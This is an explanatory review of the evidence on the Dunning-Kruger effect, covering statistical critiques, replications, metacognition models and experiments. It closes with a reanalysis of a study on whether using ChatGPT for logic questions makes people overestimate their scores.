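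Students in the bottom quartile ranked at the 13th percentile but placed their test results at the 58th. They would have guessed the 28th percentile if they had known their own scores, and the 63rd, even further off, if they had instead known the class average. So low scorers were mainly wrong about themselves, not their classmates, as Kruger and Dunning had said. But the calculation doesn't show why they misjudged themselves, because it would give the same result for students who mistook bad answers for good ones and for students who left the exam with no clear impression and guessed a typical score.

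### Dunning's reply in *The Psychologist*

In March 2022, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala revived the argument in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a cover feature in the British Psychological Society's magazine. They objected to what they called "double dipping", using the same score both to sort people by ability and to measure how wrong those people were about themselves.

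Dunning responded by citing a 2017 study by Feld, Sauermann and de Grip that avoids this problem by measuring skill separately, as McIntosh and colleagues recommend. Feld's team asked economics students to estimate their performance on an exam, but sorted them by their grades in earlier courses. The pattern shrank somewhat but remained. This is better evidence than a correction based on a reliability formula, because it doesn't require an estimate of how much luck affected the scores.

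Dunning also cited a study in which 95 medical students learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation and took a practical assessment. Of the 36 who failed, only three recognized it before watching a video of their own performance, and only 17 recognized it afterward.

Dunning offered this as a case that escapes regression artifacts, since it involves no percentiles or difference scores. It is good evidence for the pattern, but it can't settle the insight claim without the corresponding figures for the students who passed. If all 95 students had simply assumed they passed, the 59 who did would have been right and the 36 who failed would have been wrong, though nobody had any insight. The result after the video is harder to explain that way. Nineteen students watched themselves fail and still didn't recognize it, which is what one would expect if they didn't know what good resuscitation looks like.

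A survey of 1,300 Americans that Dunning cited is more of a problem for the statistical account. About a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, and that group knew the least. Uncertain guesses can weaken the link between self-rating and knowledge, but can't reverse it. If noise were the only cause, people who claimed to know the most would still know more than the others, just not as much as they claimed.

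Dunning argues that the effect is strongest where people hold a systematic wrong belief. His example is a question about what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5 percent interest, compounded every year. The answer is £265. People who think interest grows by the same amount each year answer £200 and feel sure of it, while people with no theory know that they are guessing. On this view, a reversed relationship should appear on some subjects but not in every test of logic or vocabulary.

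### Two tests of whether low scorers judge themselves worse

The corrections so far all concern the size of low scorers' overestimates. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, instead fitted a straight line to self-estimates against test results and checked whether low scorers depart from it, whatever its slope, in a way that high scorers do not. Neither a shallow slope nor general optimism can produce such a departure by itself.

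Their first check was the Glejser test, which economists use to find out whether errors spread more widely in one part of the data than in another. The researcher fits a line that predicts self-estimates from measured ability, measures how far each person's self-estimate is from the line in either direction, and correlates these distances with ability. Suppose the line predicts that people with a measured IQ of 85 will rate themselves at 105. If one says 85 and another 125, each is 20 points from the line. If people with an IQ of 120 are usually within 5 points of their prediction, the distances shrink as ability rises and the correlation is negative, which would mean that low scorers' self-estimates are more erratic.

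The second check was a quadratic regression, which adds a squared term to the line:

S = a + b × P + c × P²

Here P is measured ability and S is the self-estimate. If c is zero, the line is straight. If c is positive, it gets steeper as ability rises, so the same difference in ability goes with a larger difference in self-estimates among able people than among less able people. Gignac and Zajenkowski recommended that researchers accept the effect only when both tests support it.

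It makes sense to use the Glejser test and the quadratic regression together, because wide scatter isn't the same as lack of insight. If all weak students guessed 60 because they had no idea how they did, their guesses wouldn't scatter at all, and the Glejser test could make them look like the better judges. The quadratic regression might detect their lack of insight, since the line would be flat at the low end. The Glejser test also ignores the direction of errors, so a negative result can come from weak people who underrate themselves as well as those who overrate themselves.

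Gignac and Zajenkowski tested 929 people. The quartile graph showed the usual pattern, but the Glejser correlation was −0.05, close to zero, and the regression line was straight.

The title of their paper overstates this result. The invented group from the worked example, in which everyone guesses 65 + 0.2 × (P − 50) with the same amount of noise, would also pass both tests. Its line is straight and its errors are equally spread at every level, yet its bottom quartile still overestimates itself by 45 points. The tests can therefore count against the insight claim, and against the dual-burden claim that depends on it, but they don't show whether the pattern exists.

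### A dispute over the scale

Gignac and Zajenkowski's participants estimated their IQ indirectly, by marking one of 25 boxes to show how intelligent they were compared with other people. The researchers then converted the boxes into IQ scores from 40 to 160, at five points per box.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argued that this conversion could have hidden the effect. Someone who marks box 20 out of 25 probably means roughly the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112, but the conversion gave them a self-rated IQ of 135, which only one person in a hundred reaches. Someone who marks box 10 probably means the 40th percentile, an IQ of 96, but the conversion gave them 85. It therefore made low self-ratings too low, which shrinks the overestimates of less able people, and high self-ratings too high, which inflates the errors of able people. Hiller also noticed that the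 most able participants in this study overestimated themselves on average, whereas most studies find the opposite.

The objection matters most for the quadratic test, since whether a line is straight or curved depends on the distances between the steps of the scale. But *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), a reply to Hiller, reports that a new analysis of the same data, using the conversion Hiller recommended, again found no support for the effect.

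### Replications that disagree

Two studies co-authored by Gabriela Hofer, a psychologist at the University of Graz, each applied the quartile method and both newer tests to its own participants. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, gave 281 people three intelligence tests and asked them to estimate their general, verbal, numerical and spatial IQ. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, asked two samples to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a car tire. Independent raters scored the ideas. Participants rated their own creativity before and after the task, both in general and compared with other people, giving four results per sample.

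| Study | People | Ability | Usual quartile pattern? | Glejser correlation | Line steeper at high ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gignac and Zajenkowski | 929 | General intelligence | Yes | −0.05 | No |
| Hofer and colleagues | 281 | General intelligence | Yes | −0.06 | No |
| | | Verbal | Yes | −0.17 | Weak evidence |
| | | Numerical | No | 0.04 | Only because of one person |
| | | Spatial | Yes | 0.03 | No |
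| Lebuda and colleagues, first sample | 425 | Creativity | Yes, four of four | −0.05 to −0.13 | One of four |
| Lebuda and colleagues, second sample | 317 | Creativity | Yes, four of four | −0.06 to −0.13 | None of four |

The average self-rating and the slope of self-ratings against results are enough to predict the quartile errors in the creativity data closely. After the task, the first sample placed itself at the 43rd percentile on average, so it was slightly pessimistic. Its self-ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with its results and were less spread out, which makes the slope about 0.19. From these figures, the formula predicts that the bottom quartile will rate itself 23 points too high and the top quartile 38 points too low. The observed errors were 24 and 38 points. The most creative quartile misjudged itself most, as the formula predicts for a pessimistic group.

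The evidence for the insight claim is weak but leans slightly in its favor. All eight Glejser correlations for creativity were negative, and four differed significantly from zero. The eight results aren't independent, because they come from two samples whose members each rated themselves four times. Lebuda and colleagues acknowledged that less creative people might have a small, consistent tendency to judge themselves less accurately, and calculated that a study would need more than 780 people to detect a correlation of 0.1 reliably. They thought an effect of that size would have little practical importance.

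The strongest support in either study came from verbal intelligence, where less able people's self-estimates were more erratic (a correlation of −0.17). But the verbal test was also the least reliable of the three, at 0.65, and tests tend to be even less reliable at the extremes of ability. Lebuda and colleagues warned that this alone could weaken the link between ability and self-estimate at those extremes and so imitate the effect.

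Both studies have limits as tests of what Kruger and Dunning proposed. Hofer's participants were mostly university students with above-average scores, so few of them were unskilled in any ordinary sense. They also estimated their IQ before they took the tests, whereas Kruger and Dunning's argument concerns people who fail to notice that answers they have given are wrong. A null result from estimates made beforehand counts against the idea that less intelligent people know less about their intelligence in general, but it is weak evidence on whether they can judge their own answers.

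The main result in favor of the effect comes from Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. They used a British study that has followed a nationally representative group of people since birth. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability, and compared it with how participants had rated their schoolwork and cleverness at 10 and 16. They found the effect when they reran Gignac and Zajenkowski's models and those of a 2023 replication by Curtis Dunkel and two colleagues. Men tended to overestimate themselves and women to underestimate themselves, but the effect did not differ between them.

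Adamecz and colleagues define the effect as a closer link between ability and self-assessment among more able people, so their finding supports the insight claim as well as the pattern. In one respect it deserves more weight than the smaller studies, because luck largely averages out over 18 tests. Their measure of self-assessment is more open to question, because Hiller's warning about scales applies to people's ratings of their own cleverness. A step between answers may not represent the same difference in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and unequal steps can make a straight-line relationship look curved. Hiller had made a similar complaint about Dunkel's replication, which combined a six-point and a four-point question about how intelligent people thought they were.

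One study of political knowledge seems at first to contradict even the pattern. *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, by Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith of the University of Nebraska, used data collected from 1,985 students over eleven semesters. According to Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, the students averaged about 60 percent on a 42-question test of American government. They also rated their knowledge of politics from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning they felt able to run a presidential campaign. The ratings were modest, and about the same whether students rated themselves before or after the test.

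To measure overconfidence, Hall and Smith divided the students into fifths by test score and into fifths by self-rating, and subtracted one position from the other. The average was close to zero in every semester. But it would be near zero however students rated themselves, because each fifth contains about the same number of students in both rankings. If every student had rated their knowledge two points higher, the positions would not have changed. An average over all students also can't show whether the weakest overestimated themselves more than the strongest.

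The study does bear on optimism. Hall and Smith suggest that people assume they did better than average when asked about a test they have just taken, but answer more humbly when asked how much they know about politics in general. If so, the 15 points of optimism in the worked example and the size of the bottom quartile's error both depend partly on the wording of the question.

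## Does lack of skill cause poor self-judgment?

Unskilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but on most tasks this doesn't seem to be why they overestimate themselves more than others do. The best evidence comes from an experiment that measured people's insight on each question instead of relying on a single guess at the end. Tasks on which people confidently follow a wrong rule seem to be an exception, and these probably include Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles.

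### Three explanations of the same guess

Suppose Maya gets 8 out of 20 right on a grammar test and guesses 13, while Omar gets 18 right and guesses 16.

According to the dual-burden account, Maya guesses too high because she doesn't know the rules and so counts many wrong answers as right. Omar knows the rules and notices when an answer breaks one.

In the noise-plus-bias account, both students have only a rough idea of how they did and guess a little above a typical score. Maya's guess is therefore far above her score, and Omar's is near his. Because the account applies wherever people find it hard to know their own score, it explains why the pattern appears both when people point at dots and when they take logic exams.

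On the rational account, Maya started with a belief about her grammar, called a prior, perhaps based on her school grades. Her impression of each question is evidence, and her guess falls between the prior and what the evidence suggests. The vaguer her impressions, the closer her guess stays to the prior. "Rational" means only that she combines the two correctly; the prior itself may be far too flattering. Dunning, Johnson and colleagues (2003) accepted part of this account in *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence*, acknowledging that people judge their performance partly from preconceived notions of their skill.

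The rational account is compatible with both of the others. If Maya's impressions are as clear as Omar's, it is the noise-plus-bias account with an added explanation of why guesses move toward the middle. If her impressions are less clear than his, the insight claim is also true.

### The ten-minute logic lesson

Kruger and Dunning tried to settle the matter by changing people's skill. Their 140 students attempted the ten card puzzles and estimated their results. A random half then spent ten minutes on a packet that taught them how to test the rules in these puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their own answers right or wrong and estimated their results again.

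The bottom quartile had solved 0.3 puzzles on average, which put it at the 13th percentile.

| Bottom quartile | Guessed number right, before | After | Guessed percentile on test, before | After | Answers judged correctly, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson (19 students) | 5.3 | 1.0 | 51 | 32 | 9.3 |
| No lesson (18 students) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 55 | about 55 | 3.5 |

The lesson made the weakest students almost as good at marking their own tests as the top quartile, which judged 9.9 answers correctly. Because students were randomly assigned to take the lesson, it must have caused the change. Kruger and Dunning also argued that regression to the mean can't explain the result, since the students' test scores were already fixed when the lesson began.

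That argument rules out luck in the test as the whole explanation, but noise plus bias could still explain the result. The packet worked much like an answer key. Students in the top quartile raised their estimates after the lesson, and Kruger and Dunning themselves attributed this to the students learning that their reasoning was correct. The weakest students learned that theirs was wrong. Anyone who finds out that their method was wrong will lower their estimate, whether they had mistaken bad answers for good ones or had no idea how they had done and guessed a typical score.

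The statistical part of the argument is weaker. Kruger and Dunning reported that test performance was strongly related to metacognitive skill (0.75, where 1 is the maximum), and that students with less of this skill overestimated themselves more even when their test scores were the same. But they measured the skill by counting how many of the ten answers a student judged correctly. If every student had believed that all ten answers were right, each student's count would have equaled their test score, and the relationship would have been perfect without anyone having any insight. For a student with no right answers, each answer wrongly marked as right lowers the count by one and raises their estimated score by one, so the supposed cause and effect are nearly the same measurement.

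Card puzzles are also an unusual test because one misunderstanding can make every answer wrong. In one puzzle, the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The right cards to turn over are A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number can break the rule. A student who thinks you should turn over the cards the rule mentions will choose A and 7, and can make the same mistake on all ten puzzles while feeling sure each time. One lesson then corrects all ten answers. A grammar test covers many separate rules, so learning one of them would expose only a few mistakes.

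After the lesson, the weakest students knew almost exactly how many puzzles they had solved, but they still overestimated their rank by 19 percentile points, half as much as before. The remaining error must have come from misjudging their classmates.

### When the best performers misjudge themselves

In Burson, Larrick and Klayman's 2006 experiments, the top performers misjudged themselves most on hard tasks. This contradicts the idea that skill brings insight, which predicts that the best performers should judge themselves better than the worst, however hard the task. In one experiment, as McIntosh and Della Sala described it in the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers made quiz questions harder by requiring very precise answers, and people then rated themselves pessimistically.

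Noise plus bias predicts this reversal for any pessimistic group. Kruger and Dunning could attribute the top quartile's error to overrating everyone else, as they did in 1999, but their account doesn't explain why the weakest people become more accurate as the questions get harder. Those people hadn't gained any insight; their guesses were closer to the truth because everyone's guesses fell.

These experiments concern rank, while a related finding, the hard-easy effect, concerns people's confidence in their own answers. People tend to overestimate their chance of being right on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. Moore and Healy call it overestimation when a student who got three questions right believes it was five, and overplacement when people wrongly think they are better than others. *Social Comparison and Confidence* (Burson, Larrick and Soll, 2005) reported that hard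 tasks tend to make people overconfident but also make them think they did worse than average, and that easy tasks do the reverse.

Imprecise information can produce both results. Suppose a class usually averages 60 percent but averages 40 on a hard test. The students sense that it went badly and guess 50 for themselves. They know even less about their classmates' scores, so they guess 55 for everyone else. They have overestimated their own scores but rated themselves below average. On an easy test with an average of 80, they might guess 70 for themselves and 65 for the others, underestimating their own scores but rating themselves above average.

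Kruger and Dunning saw their finding as a version of the hard-easy effect, reasoning that a task can be hard in itself or because the person lacks the skill. That connection doesn't favor their explanation, because people with only a vague impression of their performance would also overestimate their scores on a hard test. Researchers also dispute whether the hard-easy effect is itself an artifact. In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson of Uppsala University found that it almost disappeared once they corrected for the ends of the scale and for the score appearing on both sides of the comparison.

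### A model with a prior and an error rate

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, wrote the rational account as equations and used it to test the insight claim. Their starting point is a standard formula from educational testing, which gives the chance p that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly:

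p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. The researchers raised these chances for a test with five options per question to allow for lucky guesses.

People don't always know whether an answer was right, so Jansen and colleagues added an error rate, ε, the probability that a person is mistaken about whether they got a question right. The chance of believing an answer is right is then

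(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

The first part covers right answers the person recognizes as right, and the second covers wrong answers the person mistakes for right ones. An ε of 0 means perfect insight, and an ε of 0.5 means the person judges their answers no better than a coin toss would. The prior is a bell curve of the abilities the person thinks they might have, with an average of μ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, combines the prior with the person's impressions of the questions. The model then converts the resulting belief about ability into a guessed score.

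Raising μ makes everyone's guesses more optimistic, and raising ε flattens the line of guesses against scores. In a simulated ten-question test with a neutral prior and an ε of 0, low scorers still overestimated themselves and high scorers slightly underestimated themselves, because the prior pulled every guess toward the middle.

They then compared two versions of the model. In one, ε is the same for everybody. In the other, it falls as the score rises:

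ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

The second version contains the insight claim. To choose between them, Jansen and colleagues repeated the 1999 grammar and logic tests online, using questions as close to the originals as possible. After they excluded people who failed a check on the instructions or rushed, 3,515 remained for grammar and 3,543 for logic. The grammar group averaged 10.2 correct answers out of 20 but guessed they had 12.5, and the logic group averaged 9.5 but guessed 10.9.

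The version with a falling error rate fitted better on both tests, with strong statistical evidence. The best-fitting error rate fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score in grammar, and from 0.50 to 0.35 in logic. Jansen and colleagues found that guesses rose more steeply with scores among high scorers than among low scorers, whereas Gignac and Zajenkowski found a straight line.

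But letting the error rate vary reduced the model's total squared error by only 1.0 percent for grammar and 1.6 percent for logic. The table illustrates this small effect with a simple calculation using the grammar values. It leaves out the prior and gives only the number of answers that a person would believe were right.

| Really right, of 20 | Believed right, if ε is 0.40 for everyone | Believed right, if ε falls from 0.45 to 0.35 |
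|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 11 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 12 | 13 |

In this calculation, someone with 5 right answers overestimates their score by 4 if everyone has the same error rate, and by 4.25 if low scorers have a higher one. Poor insight does produce the pattern, but nearly all of the overestimate comes from poor insight that strong and weak performers share, as the noise-plus-bias account proposes.

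Jansen and colleagues inferred the error rate, ε, from each person's one guess at their total score, without asking which answers people thought were right. They also kept the width of the prior fixed, though they showed that changing it has much the same effect as changing ε. So they described their conclusion as one about how far people revise their beliefs in response to their performance. Low scorers may be worse at recognizing wrong answers, or they may hold firmer beliefs about their ability. The two versions of the model also differ most at very low and very high scores, which few people got.

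Blind guessing may account for some of the difference. On a 20-question test with five options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about 4 right. Among such people, the difference between a score of 2 and a score of 6 is luck they can't detect, so their estimates of their scores can't rise with their actual scores. They can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but that follows from not knowing the answers and doesn't require them to be worse at judging what they do know.

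### Measuring insight one answer at a time

To separate these two possibilities, researchers ask people to rate their confidence after each answer, then compare their ratings for right and wrong answers. The measures come from signal detection theory, which separates any habit of favoring one response from the ability to tell two things apart.

Consider puzzles with two possible solutions, one on the left and one on the right. The hit rate, H, is how often a person picks the left when the left is correct. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often the same person picks the left when the right is correct. The person's sensitivity to the puzzles, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

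d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(84%) is about 1. A person with a 69% hit rate and a 31% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 1. With rates of 84% and 16%, d′ is about 2. Someone who always picks the left has equal hit and false alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

A perfect judge would rate confidence using all the information that went into the answer. For this judge, a higher d′ means a wider separation between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones. Researchers measure how well a real person's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, then calculate the d′ that a perfect judge would need to produce the same separation. This value, called meta-d′, measures metacognitive sensitivity.

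Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. Suppose Maya has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 1, while Omar has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4. Omar's confidence better distinguishes his right answers from his wrong ones. But Maya's efficiency is 1 and Omar's is 0.7, which means only Maya makes full use of what she knows.

Sensitivity usually rises with performance because someone who sees nothing in a puzzle and guesses feels the same about their right answers as their wrong ones, however self-aware they are. Efficiency adjusts for this limit in the comparison.

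Researchers also calculate metacognitive bias, a person's general tendency to feel confident. They average confidence in right answers and in wrong answers separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages, so that people don't seem more confident just because they got more answers right.

### The Edinburgh experiment

McIntosh and colleagues used these measures in a Registered Report, a type of study whose plan a journal reviews and accepts before the researchers collect the data. Their 151 valid participants were students and graduates, mostly from the University of Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants had up to 17 seconds to study it before choosing between two solutions.

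The first 48 puzzles measured skill, and the next 90 measured performance. After each of the 90, participants rated their confidence from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect). Because separate puzzles measured skill and error, luck in the test could not create the pattern.

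As usual, less skilled people overestimated themselves more, with a correlation between skill and overestimation of −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. Which group made the biggest errors depended on the average guess. People placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, so the least skilled made the biggest errors about rank. But they guessed an average score of 62 when the real average was 78, so the most skilled made the biggest errors about score. The same people on the same puzzles thus produced both the classic graph and its reverse, which the noise-plus-bias account predicts and the dual-burden account doesn't.

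The measures of insight had different relationships with performance:

| Measure | Correlation with performance (d′) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.66 | Weak performers were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.13 | No clear difference in how well people used what they knew |
| Metacognitive bias | 0.30 | Weak performers were less confident |

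Everyone was about equally unsure of their wrong answers, but strong performers were much more confident in their right ones. The weakest performers were right barely more often than chance, and their confidence averaged about 2.3, which might seem too high. McIntosh and colleagues replied that strong performers gave the same rating when they got a puzzle wrong, so 2.3 may be how people express doubt on this scale. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a scale without percentages whether anyone's confidence was too high.

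The researchers then used path analysis, which splits a correlation into the parts that run through different intermediate variables. The link between skill and errors in guessed rank was −0.54. The part through performance was −0.69, and the part through the three metacognitive measures was +0.15, so insight slightly weakened the link. For guessed scores, the best-fitting version gave a similar result.

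Some of this was bound to happen, because the difference score subtracts performance. The analysis also assumes that better insight shifts everyone's errors in the same direction, but it should lower the guesses of weak performers and raise those of strong ones, and a single average can hide these opposite effects. McIntosh and colleagues also reported that a model with performance alone did far better than the fuller models on a standard index of fit. That result is not good evidence, because the index can compare only models that predict the same data, and its value fell by more than a thousand points whenever a metacognitive measure was removed from the model. The correlations in the table are stronger evidence than the path analysis.

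### Pointing at dots of different sizes

An experiment that directly changes people's performance avoids these problems. *Wise Up* (McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues, 2019) reports one, run as a follow-up to pointing and memory tasks in which less skilled people had shown poorer insight.

The researchers measured each person's accuracy, then gave less accurate people larger dots and more accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit the dot about half the time. The less skilled people still had poorer insight, but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others did. Poor insight was therefore not enough to produce the pattern once performance was equal.

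The difference in insight can't come from different success rates, because everyone succeeded equally often. It is closer to a difference in efficiency, which the puzzle experiment didn't find. But Kruger and Dunning didn't expect their argument to hold for physical skills like pointing, since a golfer, for example, can see a bad shot. Reasoning puzzles are closer to their own tests, and on the puzzles the unskilled seemed to lack only the information.

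### Whether lower sensitivity supports Kruger and Dunning

McIntosh and colleagues concluded that their results refute the dual-burden account. They regard lower sensitivity without lower efficiency as uninteresting, because people who lack the information to answer a question also lack the information to judge their answer. They read Kruger and Dunning's statement that the same skills produce and evaluate competence as implying that weak performers should also be less efficient.

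Kruger and Dunning's text can also be read as a claim about sensitivity, because they defined metacognitive skill partly as the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. They wrote that a person needs the same knowledge to recognize a correct judgment as to make one. If so, a perfect judge with little knowledge and a perfect judge with a lot would both have an efficiency of 1, and efficiency wouldn't rise with skill. The Edinburgh results therefore support the insight claim as Kruger and Dunning stated it, even if that claim is close to a truism.

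The results count against the next step in their argument, that people who miss their errors will feel successful. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones also fails to recognize successes, and would naturally feel doubt. The weak performers in Edinburgh were less confident than the strong ones. People with good insight can also be optimistic. Simons reported in *Unskilled and optimistic* that people made overconfident predictions even though they had a well-calibrated idea of their skill relative to others.

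A more recent study points the other way. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), of United Arab Emirates University, gave 383 undergraduates a 20-question English test and asked them to judge each answer and give an overall estimate. They reported that low performers were highly confident in both their right and their wrong answers, and took this as support for the dual-burden account. They presented the work in May as a poster, *How Single Mistakes Go Undetected By Low Performers*, at the Association for Psychological Science's convention.

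Similar confidence in right and wrong answers shows low sensitivity, which is consistent with all three explanations. High confidence in wrong answers is more informative, because the weak performers in Edinburgh didn't show it. But it supports the dual-burden claim only if low performers were surer of their wrong answers than high performers were of theirs. Otherwise the whole group may have been optimistic.

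The two results could both be right, because the tasks differ. People who can't find the pattern in a grid of shapes usually know they haven't found it, but a student who has learned a grammar rule wrongly can apply it as confidently as someone who has learned it correctly. McIntosh and colleagues allow for this exception, in which people systematically follow a mistaken rule, though they consider it untypical. It would cover the card puzzles and Dunning's example of compound interest. How much of the Dunning-Kruger effect it covers depends on how often people's mistakes come from wrong rules rather than from having no rule.

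## Does working with AI make people overestimate their scores?

The evidence so far doesn't show that working with AI makes people overestimate their scores. In the study that journalists and other researchers usually cite for this claim, people who solved logic questions with a chatbot overestimated their scores by nearly four points out of twenty, and people who worked alone overestimated theirs by the same amount.

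### The first study and its borrowed comparison group

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) reported two studies in which people answered LSAT logic questions. All the figures below come from the second version of their preprint, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, revised in January 2025. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the work in its February 2026 issue as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

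Participants with AI answered 20 questions and had to send ChatGPT-4o at least one prompt for each. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly "using the AI". This wording refers to their joint score with the AI, so it is fair to compare their estimates with that score.

In Study 1, 246 people working with AI scored 12.98 points on average but estimated 16.50, an overestimate of about 3.5 points. The study had no unaided group, so Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without help several years earlier, in a study by Jansen and colleagues. Those people overestimated their scores by about 1.4 points. On this comparison, AI seems to add about two points of overestimation.

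The two groups differed in more than their access to ChatGPT. Jansen's participants gave one estimate at the end, whereas Fernandes's participants also predicted their own score and the AI's before they started, then rated their confidence twenty times. Any of this could have changed their final estimate.

### The control group in the second study

For Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half worked with ChatGPT and half without. Because participants in Study 1 may not have judged themselves carefully, the researchers offered everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their own score. After exclusions, 245 AI users and 207 unaided people remained.

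| Group | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Jansen and colleagues, without AI | 3,543 | 9.45 | about 10.9 | about 1.4 |
| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

The unaided people in Study 2 scored almost the same as Jansen's participants on the same questions, but their guesses of their own scores were nearly three points higher. Jansen's older sample was therefore a poor baseline, and the two-point effect disappears with Study 2's unaided group as the baseline. AI users in Study 2 overestimated their scores by 0.09 points less than that group did.

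The reported effect sizes make it possible to work out how uncertain that difference is. Each effect size is a group's average overestimate divided by the spread of individual errors, so the spread was about 3.3 points with AI and 4.8 without. Dividing each spread by the square root of the number of people gives the uncertainty of each average, 0.21 and 0.33 points. The uncertainty of the difference is

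√(0.21² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.39

An approximate 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of −0.09, from about −0.9 to +0.7. The data are compatible with AI lowering overestimation by up to about 0.9 points or raising it by up to about 0.7, but not with a two-point increase.

AI users scored 3.6 points higher than unaided people, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 points higher. If the groups were otherwise alike, AI users accounted almost exactly for the AI's help when estimating their scores.

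People's confidence ratings for single answers don't show extra overconfidence with AI either. AI users' confidence averaged roughly 85 out of 100, and they got 67 percent of the questions right. Unaided people averaged about 75 and got 49 percent right. If the ratings are read as percentages, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 18 points with AI and 27 without. AI users were more confident in their wrong answers (83 against 73), but also in their right ones (86 against 78).

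Fernandes and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a statistic that is 0.5 if confidence is no guide and 1 if a person is always surer of the right answers than the wrong ones. AI users in Study 1 averaged 0.62, which the researchers described as very low sensitivity and took as a sign that people fail to monitor their work with AI. In Study 2, AI users again averaged 0.62 and unaided people averaged 0.61, so sensitivity was no lower with ChatGPT.

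Their statistical model gives a less clear answer. It starts from a person's skill, θ, which sets the chance of answering a question correctly, and predicts the person's estimate from

(θ + b) / σ

where b is bias, a general tendency to guess too high, and σ is noise, which blurs the link between skill and estimate. In Study 1, b was 0.45 for AI users and 0.23 for Jansen's participants, and the researchers wrote that AI had doubled the bias. In Study 2, b was 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without, and the plausible ranges overlapped heavily. So the bias term was no larger with AI once there was a proper control group. But b is hard to compare across groups because the model divides it by σ, which was 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without. With those values, someone with an even chance on each question would guess about 14.2 right with AI and 13.8 without, a slight difference in the opposite direction.

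The researchers mention at the end of their Study 2 results that overestimation was "slightly larger for the no-AI group." In their abstract, they report only that people overestimated themselves with AI and that Study 2 replicated the findings of Study 1.

### Why regression to the mean is not to blame

The term that distorts the 1999 graph in the formula for the difference score is (1 − b) × (P − mean P), where b is the slope of guesses against results and P is a person's result. This term averages to zero over a whole group, because deviations above and below the mean cancel out. The group's average difference score is therefore the average guess minus the average result, whatever the slope.

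Luck on the test doesn't bias this comparison either, because Fernandes and colleagues grouped people by access to ChatGPT, not by score, so each group should have had a similar share of lucky and unlucky people. The claim that AI makes people overestimate themselves has a simpler problem than the 1999 graph. Study 1 had no control group of its own, and most accounts of Study 2 ignore its control group.

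A seemingly careful analysis could repeat the 1999 problem. Suppose a researcher compared AI users only with unaided people who scored as well as they did, around 13.3. In the unaided group, estimates rose by about 0.29 points for each extra point of score, so unaided people with that score would have guessed about 14.7 on average. AI users guessed 17.1, so AI would seem to add 2.4 points of overconfidence. But this would be mainly because the researcher had picked unaided people with unusually high scores for their group, whose guesses don't rise as much as their scores.

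### Weaknesses of the comparison

Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 unaided people but only 5 of the 250 AI users. Most of the excluded people had finished too quickly, which is easier without a chatbot to consult. The AI users took 52 minutes on average, and the unaided people took 25. Exclusions this uneven can make two groups differ even if they were alike at the start.

The exclusions could have hidden a one-point increase in overestimation from AI only if the 43 excluded people had underestimated their scores by about 2.4 points on average. That seems unlikely, because people who rush through a test and answer at random usually seem to overestimate themselves. Including them would probably have made the unaided group look more overconfident.

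A bigger worry is that participants may not have been randomly assigned. The researchers wrote that they "split" the sample into two groups, but didn't say whether they did so at random. If they recruited the groups separately, people who signed up for a long session with a chatbot may have differed from people who signed up for a short one without it. This is worth checking before relying on the comparison.

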